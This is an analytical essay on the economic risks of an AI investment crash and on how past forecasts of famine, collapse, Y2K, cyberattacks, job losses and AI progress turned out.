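A simple example shows why this matters. A bank has $100 of loans, funded with $4 of its own money and $96 that it borrowed. If $2 of the loans go bad, the bank loses half its own money. To restore the ratio of 4 to 100, it has to shrink its loans from $98 to $50, so a loss of $2 removes $48 of credit from businesses and families who had nothing to do with the bad loans. If $5 goes bad instead, the bank can't repay its lenders in full, and they start to worry about other banks.

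The dotcom boom also had a form of circular financing. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, promised its customers about $8 billion in loans to buy its products, and many of those customers went bankrupt. The bankruptcies ruined Lucent's shareholders and eliminated thousands of jobs, but the banking system survived.

AI debt is still small next to the mortgages that started the 2007 crisis. Risky "subprime" mortgages came to about $1.3 trillion then, or 9% of American output. The $650 billion of debt in the IMF's 14 deals is about 2% of output today, although it leaves out other AI borrowing. If American banks held all of that debt and lost half of it, they would lose about an eighth of their own money. But many of the lenders are insurers, pension funds and foreigners.

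This could change if the boom continues, making a crash in 2030 much more dangerous than one in 2027. If companies borrowed half of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10 trillion and lenders lost half of what they lent, the loss would be $2.5 trillion, about as much as American banks' total equity today.

### How deep an AI crash might go

A crash would first reduce investment and household spending. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a repeat of the dotcom crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and reduce economic growth by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment. The table below builds on her estimate and assumes that half of the AI equipment Americans buy is imported, so half of any cut in spending on it would hurt other countries instead.

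| Assumption or result | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI investment | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Loss of American output from lower investment | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Household wealth lost | $5 trillion | $20 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Spending cut per dollar of wealth lost | 2 cents | 3 cents | 4 cents |
| Loss of output from lower household spending | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Multiplier, as shops and builders lose sales | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
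| Total loss of output | 0.6% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Without these losses, the economy would grow by about 2.3%. If the full loss came in one year, output would still grow in the mild case, but it would shrink by a little over 0.5% in the middle case and by about 4.4% in the severe one. The middle case resembles the dotcom crash, when growth slowed from about 4% in 2000 to 1% in 2001. The severe case is about as bad as the 2007–09 recession.

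An AI crash would most likely fall between those two, and closer to the dotcom crash if it came within the next year or so. Even the severe case is less than half of the 10% fall that counts as economic collapse, the third degree of severity. A collapse in the United States would probably require a wave of lender failures and a weak government response, on top of everything in the table. Smaller countries have less protection. Latvia lost about a fifth of its output after 2007, when foreign banks stopped lending. This time, the most exposed countries are probably those that depend on selling hardware, such as South Korea, whose exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

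Banks look fairly strong. The IMF tested how they would cope with a fall in AI shares combined with higher energy prices, inflation and bond yields. Most stayed sound, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less money of their own than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier, Vamvakidis and Wu report. Such banks would lend less, but they would not have failed. Lenders other than banks are harder to judge. Some funds have promised companies loans on demand, and if many companies asked at once, the funds might not have enough cash.

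Ordinary households are in better financial shape than in 2007. The IMF thinks they are unlikely to start a crisis because their debts have become less of a burden in recent years and their net worth has grown.

### The case that the spending is sound

Unlike many dotcom companies, the firms at the centre of the AI boom make large profits. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, says the biggest data-centre operators entered the boom with plenty of cash. Profits have "proven elusive", as Landymore puts it, mainly for AI laboratories and their customers.

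Georgieva's extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the world's output about 5% larger after ten years. With output now roughly $120 trillion a year, that would add $6 trillion a year, so even $10 trillion of American spending could pay for itself quickly. But the companies that build the data centres may not get that money, because competition could force them to pass most of it on to customers through lower prices. This happened with railways and fibre-optic cables, whose builders often went bankrupt even though transport and internet access became cheap.

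Timing matters more for AI than it did for railways. A bankrupt railway's tracks were still useful 20 years later, but today's chips will be obsolete if companies take ten years to learn how to use AI well. Georgieva thinks people expect too much of new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. If she is right, the spending on AI could end in a crash even if it benefits the world eventually.

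### What governments could do

After the dotcom crash, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in stages from 6.5% to 1%. It had less room to cut at the start of 2026, and inflation makes cutting harder. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF does not expect underlying American inflation to return to 2% until mid-2028. A crash would itself help lower inflation, because people would spend less. The Federal Reserve could also lend to sound banks that run short of cash, as it did in 2008.

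Governments could send households money, but they owe much more than they did in 2000. Georgieva told the IMF's annual meeting that "a heavy load of public debt" limits their options, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). Andersson and colleagues make the same point about Europe. Still, a government with large debts can usually borrow in a recession if investors trust it. It can also rescue the economy without rescuing AI companies, by letting them fail and protecting the banks that lent to them.

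Acting before a crash costs the least. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to limit how much banks can lend to AI companies and private funds, and to require banks to hold more capital against those loans.

### Food in poor countries

In rich countries, benefits could prevent most of the hunger after a crash. Poor countries often can't afford such benefits, and many are already in a weak position. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel. Xinhua adds that many low-income countries that import energy face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes.

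A crash would reduce their income from exports and from relatives abroad, but some of its effects would help them. Oil usually gets cheaper in a global recession, and in the IMF's worst scenario the dollar weakens, which would make food imports more affordable.

If an AI crash reduced incomes in sub-Saharan Africa by a third as much as the 2009 crisis did, the World Bank economists' method would suggest roughly 10,000 to 17,000 extra infant deaths. These deaths would be spread across the region and would not amount to famine, the fourth degree of severity. The danger of famine would be greatest in places like Sudan, where war has already caused it and people depend on aid that donors might cut.

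## How did earlier predictions of famine and breakdown turn out?

It is too early to judge most of the 2026 warnings, but people have forecast mass hunger and breakdown for decades, and many of those forecasts have passed their deadlines.

### The famines of the 1970s

In *Famine 1975!*, published in 1967, the brothers William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired American diplomat, argued that by 1975 poor countries would need far more grain than the United States could give away. They proposed triage, the army surgeons' practice of leaving the worst wounded to die in order to save others, and listed India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries they considered beyond saving. The fear was reasonable at the time, because India's monsoon had failed two years in a row and the country had imported about 10 million tonnes of grain in 1966.

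Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, made the most famous forecast. In a 1967 article, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve "sometime between 1970 and 1985", according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). A year later, in *The Population Bomb*, he predicted that the famines would come in the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the book's prologue, where he wrote that they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

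Ehrlich's forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million, or 20 million a year over a decade. About 45 million people a year were dying from all causes around 1970, so the forecast implied a rise of more than 40% in the death rate. Instead, the rate fell from 12 or 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to about 10 in the early 1980s. There were famines, but Smith College's *What Happened?* estimates that the world food crisis of 1972–75 killed about two million people, around 1% of Ehrlich's minimum. Population Connection's *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death*, which is sympathetic to him, counts several million famine deaths since the late 1960s.

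The Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million and says the famine death rate has fallen by more than 96% since Ehrlich's time. Ehrlich was wrong whichever starting point is used, but the 96% figure overstates the trend a little because the 1960s include much of China's famine of 1959–61, the deadliest on record.

The main reason was new crops. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, while its population grew by about 12%. According to Econlib (2014), India was self-sufficient in grain by 1974, though that date is slightly early, since India still imported several million tonnes in some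 years of the mid-1970s. By the 1990s, it was turning down American food aid and giving aid to others, according to the World Hunger Education Service's *India's Conquest of Famine* (2026).

The Paddocks knew about Borlaug's wheat but thought it would not be enough. They badly misjudged how fast farmers would adopt it. Ehrlich also misread some of his evidence. His book opens with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi in 1966, but Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris had about 8 million. According to Smithsonian Magazine, most of Delhi's newcomers had moved there for work.

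Ehrlich's defenders can't credit his warning with preventing the famines he predicted. He had said no programme could prevent them, and India had begun importing Borlaug's seed before his book came out. But the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how the fear his warning spread helped win support for population control in India. Under Indira Gandhi's emergency rule in the mid-1970s, the government recorded more than 8 million sterilisations in one year, many of them under pressure.

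### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a different kind of claim from Ehrlich's book, though the two are often listed together as failed prophecies. The team built a computer model, World3, that simulates how population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect each other. In its "standard run", industry uses up the richest ores and oilfields first, so extracting the rest takes more and more capital. That leaves less to invest in factories and farms, until output, food supply and finally population decline.

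The team said this decline would come within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged. In a run with twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead, and in runs with early limits on population and industry there was no collapse. The team said the curves showed tendencies and were not predictions for particular years.

Critics nevertheless accused the book of predicting that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found any more. The formula is

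years left = ln(1 + growth rate × years left at today's consumption) ÷ growth rate

In the table, oil would last 31 years at constant consumption, or about 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9% a year. With five times as much oil, it would last 155 years at constant consumption but only 50 with that growth. The comparison was meant to show that even a huge discovery adds surprisingly little time while consumption grows exponentially. The 20-year figure was part of that illustration, and readers who took it as a forecast wrongly counted it as a failed prediction.

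Several researchers have compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner found the closest match with a scenario that ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington tested four scenarios in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). Two fitted best, one with a steep decline and the other with a moderate decline. She could not tell which of the two the world was following because they diverge significantly only after 2020. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the data better. It still produced a collapse in the coming decade, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

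These results support the predictions of collapse less than they seem to. Until the turning point, the scenarios mostly show growth, so many other models that predicted growth would have fitted the data too. The collapse depends on how much of the planet's resources are left and how harmful pollution is, and Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) warn that those parts of the model are hard to check against available data. Researchers who refit a model every decade can also keep postponing the collapse it predicts.

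Resilience forecasts that industrial output will start to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2026, but it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

### The year 2000 fault

The closest precedent for a warning about all of society's software is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 their programs would read "00" as 1900. A program that subtracted 98 from 00 to find the age of a loan would get minus 98 years. Banks, power companies, hospitals and shops all had systems with this shortcut, and people knew in advance the date when it would cause errors.

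Official forecasts were cautious. In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) said it could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist". By September, it thought failures abroad could bring higher energy prices, supply shortages and "even a mild economic downturn" to the United States. It was most worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Outside government, some forecasts were much worse. Ed Yardeni, the chief economist of Deutsche Bank's American securities firm, put the chance of a global recession at 70%, and the writer Gary North expected the power grid and the banks to fail.

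The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, or around $360 per person, and some estimates are twice as high. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at £20 billion. Estimates for the whole world range from $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?*

Hundreds of Y2K faults did occur. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists late payments by Medicare (the American health insurance programme for older people), faults in emergency phone lines and a spy satellite that worked badly for a time. Cash machines in four countries would not pay out, tills failed in Germany, Greece and Norway, and an Italian court system erased all its data for 1999, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. About 15% of small French businesses reported malfunctions. But no region lost power, and engineers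 fixed most of the faults quickly.

The true number of failures was probably higher. Thirty-two governments, including those of Britain and Germany, told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Companies also had no reason to publicise their mistakes.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The committee judged that the money was well spent, but it had urged people to spend it for almost two years, so it was judging its own advice. Slate found in 2009 that no government or university had studied the question since.

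We can't tell from America's quiet New Year alone whether engineers had removed a grave danger or there had never been much danger, since we would expect the same result either way. The preparedness paradox makes such cases hard to judge, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks false afterwards.

Countries that did little to prepare for Y2K provide a better test of the predictions. Nextgov reports that Russia's defence ministry skipped the line-by-line check of its programs because it lacked time. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, had expected "significant blowouts" in countries that started late. She said their absence was "plaguing all of us, although some people won't admit it", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, an article reposted by the Cult Education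 Institute.

However, some of those countries had done more than it seemed. Critics of the spending often cited Italy's £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly explains that this covered only the running costs of a coordinating body. The committee found that many late starters did a lot in the last two months of 1999, using tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies had repaired the computer systems in their local branches. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, and others ran equipment by hand or had extra staff standing by. Many poorer countries also had fewer computers that could fail.

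An example with invented numbers shows how much these details matter. Suppose someone first thinks the fault is equally likely to be a grave danger or a nuisance. The late-starting countries had a 90% chance of a quiet New Year if it was a nuisance, but only a 10% chance if it was grave and they had done nothing. Their quiet New Year would then cut the probability of a grave danger from 50% to 10%. If late repairs had raised that 10% chance to 60%, the same quiet New Year would cut the probability of a grave danger only to 40%.

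Evidence about the fault itself avoids this problem. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, lifts and electrical equipment, to fail. Analysis of tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. At that rate, a waterworks with 10,000 such chips would most likely have had no failures, even without repairs, rather than the 200 to 300 implied by the earlier estimate. Fears of blackouts and dry taps were probably exaggerated, because they depended heavily on those chips failing.

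Engineers who set clocks forward could see programs fail, so the danger to record-keeping was real. Some unrepaired programs also did harm. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, in northern England, miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women, who were then wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The repairs therefore probably prevented a great deal of chaos in billing, payroll and medical records, but society probably would not have broken down without them.

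Monitoring agencies warned of severe hunger in Somalia from late 2010, but little aid arrived in time, and about 260,000 people died. In 2022, they warned of famine there again, and donors sent enough aid that no famine was declared. The two cases were not identical, since an armed group had kept many aid agencies out in 2011, but the deaths after the earlier warning make it much harder to dismiss the 2022 warning as a false alarm.

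The outages of November 2026 may turn out to be another example of the paradox. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Adam Segal also blames hurried repairs for many of the company failures. The host, James Lindsay, suggests that a delayed flight may be worth accepting to prevent a far worse hack. Passengers could see the delay but not any hack that the repairs prevented. The fridge attacks are easier to judge, because many shops did not act on the October warning and some of them lost their cooling in November.

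### Thirty-five years of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) reports that the security writer Winn Schwartau warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. CIA director John Deutch used the phrase in 1996, according to Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*. The best-known version came from Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, who said in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012) that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He gave no date or probability, and he was urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill.

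Unlike Ehrlich's forecast, this warning had no deadline, so it could never fail outright. But the people who repeated it usually spoke as if the attack was close. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Lawson, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, and his colleague Michael Middleton traced the phrase through 25 years of American debate. They found that government officials drove the warnings, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and that journalists repeated them uncritically.

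In 2020, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* that there had never been a catastrophic cyberattack, meaning one that caused casualties and destruction on a large scale. No publicly known attack since then meets that definition. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* looks at 25 years of economic losses and finds that cyberattacks cost less than the hurricanes and hailstorms of an ordinary year.

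Lewis (2017) compares the warnings to those about bombers in the 1930s, when many people expected a few air raids to cause panic, riots and the fall of governments. British planners estimated in 1937 that bombing could kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. It killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War, and the government did not fall. The planners were right that bombing would kill many civilians, but they greatly overestimated how many and underestimated how well people would cope.

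Lawson argued in October 2026 that AI companies had adopted the old script, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath, or fear of it, will make Washington act. He traces the companies' "day after" exercises to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and to exercises that the research organisation RAND developed in the 1990s. In one RAND scenario, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson observes that, thirty years later, America is at war with Iran, and cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response. The attack on French fridges, which France later blamed on Iran, fits his argument because it was costly but nothing like the RAND scenario.

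He also thinks such stories do harm by directing officials' attention to the wrong threats. Before September 2001, American security experts worried a great deal about computer attacks and biological weapons, but the hijackers used knives and airliners. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019), he and Middleton make the same argument about 2016, when Russia used stolen emails to interfere in the American election while many officials were protecting power stations. This part of his case is weaker, because better-protected power stations did not make the stolen emails any more useful to Russia, and a government can prepare for more than one kind of attack.

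Lawson has good evidence that these warnings predict little by themselves, especially when they come from people who want a law or a contract. Their poor record helps us judge how far to trust the people giving them, but it is much weaker evidence of what attackers can do now, which Lawson spends little time on.

### Skill and motive

*An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why the attacks did not come. It disputes a famous statistic that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports of intrusions, guessed that people reported only 0.2% of them, and multiplied by 500. The article also notes that a main author of a report calling for $580 million in security research was an executive at a company that sold such services.

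It also argued that few people could write a really effective virus, because doing so required intimate knowledge of the target's software and hardware. No school taught this, and ordinary programming jobs paid better. Intruders without inside knowledge of a system could only wander around in it. This was a good argument in 1998, but it depends on a shortage of expertise, and the tests on simulated networks suggest that AI can now supply much of what was missing.

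Lewis gave a fuller explanation in 2009 in *The "Korean" Cyber Attacks and Their Implications for Cyber Conflict*. He wrote that armed forces could already damage critical infrastructure but were unlikely to do so outside a larger war. Non-state groups could not yet do it, but he expected them to be able to buy the means from criminals in less than a decade. That prediction was roughly right, since the gang behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown rented its ransomware to other criminals.

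On this account, states lacked a motive and everyone else lacked the skill. AI mostly changes who has the skill. The journalist Nicole Perlroth argues, in a thread reposted by Menon, that AI has put powerful attack tools in the hands of minor states, criminals and "digital arsonists". She says that people are finding three times as many serious flaws as a year earlier, and that attackers now first use a flaw, on average, seven days before it is made public. She does not dispute that faulty updates caused most of the November outages.

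Motives can also change. Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) objects that peacetime is a poor guide to a major war, since Russia and China have already placed malware in the American grid. That is a fair objection to any forecast for a war between great powers, but it is not a reason to expect such a war in the next year.

The 35 years since 1991 without a catastrophic attack are also too short a record to show that the risk is very small. If the chance of such an attack had been 2% a year, there would be a 49% chance of seeing none in that time. Even at 8% a year, there would be about a 5% chance. The record rules out the idea that an attack was always imminent, but it doesn't rule out a yearly risk of several percent. And if AI has made attacks much easier since 2025, only the last year or two of the record applies to the present risk.

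### Disasters that did come

Some warnings of disaster were right. In September 2019, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. It caused around 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and world output fell by about 3% in 2020. The panel had given no date, and its warning came so soon before the pandemic by chance, but epidemiologists had said for years that such a pandemic would come.

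The Texas grid failure of 2021 had an even more specific warning. A cold spell in February 2011 had frozen power stations and caused rolling outages, and federal regulators recommended that owners protect their equipment against the cold. Many did not, and ten years later power stations froze again and caused outages on a much larger scale.

In 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans, and estimated that it would kill about 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the following year and killed fewer than 2,000, partly because far more residents left beforehand than the planners had assumed. As with the British bombing estimate, the experts predicted the right kind of disaster but greatly overestimated the deaths. People flee, improvise and help each other in ways that are hard to model.

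Other disasters surprised nearly everyone. Official forecasters missed the financial crisis of 2007–08, the worst since the 1930s, even when it was only months away. In March 2007, Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The next month, the IMF forecast world growth of nearly 5% for both 2007 and 2008. A few economists had seen the danger, including Raghuram Rajan, who warned central bankers in 2005 that banks were taking hidden risks.

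### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

| | The disaster came | It did not come, or was far smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts warned | Covid-19, Texas 2021, Hurricane Katrina, Somalia 2011 | The famines of the 1970s, Y2K, "cyber Pearl Harbor" so far |
| Few experts warned | The 2008 financial crisis | Most things in most years |

Articles about failed doomsayers take all their examples from the top right of this table. This is selection bias, because the writer chooses cases by their outcome. Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings and 10 come true. A sceptic could list 20 famous failures and conclude that such warnings are always wrong, while a campaigner could list the 10 successes and conclude that ignoring experts is dangerous. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show that one in ten warnings came true.

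Famous forecasts are more likely to have failed, because extreme forecasts attract more attention and are more likely to be wrong. Ehrlich reached a huge audience on the *Tonight Show* because his forecast was extreme. The agencies that warned about Somalia in 2010 published dry reports, and hardly anyone remembers them for predicting disaster. Warnings that come true also stop looking like predictions, because the event seems obvious in hindsight, as a pandemic did after 2020.

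In an earlier paper, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson suggests that some advocates exaggerate because they are frustrated that nobody pays attention to a threat they think is real. If so, the failure of an exaggerated warning doesn't show that the worry behind it was unfounded.

A fair count of how often such predictions came true would need a list of every serious warning made in a given period, written down before anyone knew the result. Nobody has made such a list for societal breakdown, so there is no reliable success rate to apply to the forecasts of 2026.

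### What survivors cannot see

Human extinction can never appear in the historical record, because nobody would be left to write it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of extinction every century, about one would still be inhabited after ten centuries. Its historians would see ten centuries without extinction and conclude that their world was very safe, even though it had faced a 50% risk in each of them. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow". Philosophers still disagree about how to correct for it.

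The problem is much smaller for famine, blackouts and economic collapse. A famine that killed a tenth of the population would leave survivors to record it, and historians know a great deal about famines that killed far larger shares. Decades without a national blackout of several weeks are therefore real evidence that such blackouts are rare. Humanity's survival so far is much weaker evidence against Hinton's "significant chance" of extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe that outcome.

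## How reliable are forecasts about technology, jobs and AI?

Nobody has listed every warning of societal breakdown, but several researchers have graded whole lists of technology forecasts. Those lists include forgotten forecasts, so they are a fairer test of reliability than a collection of famous mistakes.

### Grading a list from 1967

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 inventions they thought very likely to arrive by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% got an average grade of "Okay" or better, meaning the invention had arrived.

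The experts gave their best grades to forecasts such as the use of computers throughout business and cheap worldwide communication, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to falling costs, which let more people experiment with computers, leading to more inventions and even lower costs. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, also found that electronics was the only area where change had exceeded 1960s expectations. He added that automated grocery shops had become possible, but people didn't want them.

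Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% of the inventions on their list to come true. They got 45% right, which could be impressive for a list of surprising inventions but is far below what they expected. People who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are usually right 70–80% of the time, so Kahn and Wiener were more overconfident than people with no training in forecasting usually are on such questions.

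*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined American predictions and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did about as well as everyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Forecasters who grade themselves report better results. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues scored 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, they judged that a little under half of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 were correct.

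Accuracy also depends on the forecasting method. In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts and found that those based on numerical trends were the most accurate about when something would happen, while experts were best at judging whether it would happen at all. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, and forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too early.

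### One, five and ten years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest study of expert judgement about politics and economics. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected about 82,000 probabilities from 284 experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts barely beat someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field.

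For AI, the longest published series of one-year forecasts comes from the annual State of AI Report, which grades its own.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 69 forecasts about AI, 2018–2025 (State of AI Report) | 1 year | 48%, and another 19% in part |
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | 10 years | A little under half |
| Kurzweil's for 2019 | 20 years | About a quarter |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 (Albright) | 33 years | About 45% |
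| American forecasts of 1890–1940 (Wise) | Mostly decades | Less than half |

Some forecasters made bolder claims than others, and bolder claims are less likely to prove correct, so the accuracy rates don't fall steadily with time.

Extending the current trend is hard to beat for forecasts one year ahead, and a forecaster needs a good reason to depart from it. Tetlock found that expert accuracy fell towards chance at five years. At ten years, a forecaster may get the direction right, but the predicted date is unreliable. The insiders' warning of a major event within 6 to 12 months covers the period that is easiest to forecast, but it concerns a rare event, and extending a trend does little to help predict those. Dario Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years extends well into the range where Tetlock's experts did badly.

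### Predictions of the end of work

Articles about automation often cite three earlier predictions of mass unemployment that failed. None of the three set a date for it.

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", but he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that by 2030 people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and could share the remaining work in 15-hour weeks. Output per person in Britain and the United States is already in that range. But most full-time employees in both countries still work more than 35 hours a week, because people used much of the gain to buy more goods instead of working less.

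In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, so jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income. The memorandum called for the government to guarantee everyone an income. It gave no year for mass unemployment but said the change had already begun. American unemployment then fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and employers added more than eight million jobs. Tax cuts and the Vietnam War helped, so the boom doesn't prove that automation was harmless, but the group was wrong about what was happening at the time. A presidential commission came closer to the truth in 1966, when it concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but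 not the need for work.

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known modern estimate of how many jobs computers could do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and on data about how much each job needs dexterity, creativity and social skill, then applied it to 702 occupations. The model put 47% of American jobs at high risk, meaning at least a 70% chance that computers could do them, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Many newspapers reported the figure as a forecast of jobs lost, although Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs companies would automate.

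Over the next decade, American employment grew by well over 10 million. That doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, since a company can keep paying people for work that a computer could do. But their ranking of occupations has held up poorly. They gave software application developers only about a 4% chance of automation, and software has become one of the first fields where AI does much of the work.

Fewer past forecasts have failed outright than people think, but serious economists did raise a false alarm in 1964. The historical record also favours the view that new jobs replace old ones, although no earlier machine could do the new jobs too.

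### When AI came early

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including many questions that would be settled within a few years. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

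A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On this question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One miss could be bad luck, but the superforecasters also gave only a 7–20% chance to the results on three other AI tests. All four misses probably come from the same mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

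The tournament's participants also overestimated progress on some questions, predicting that machines would capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than a rule that simply extended the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. We therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate of a disaster to trust.

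Forecasts about research mathematics were even further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve a great open problem around 2054. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

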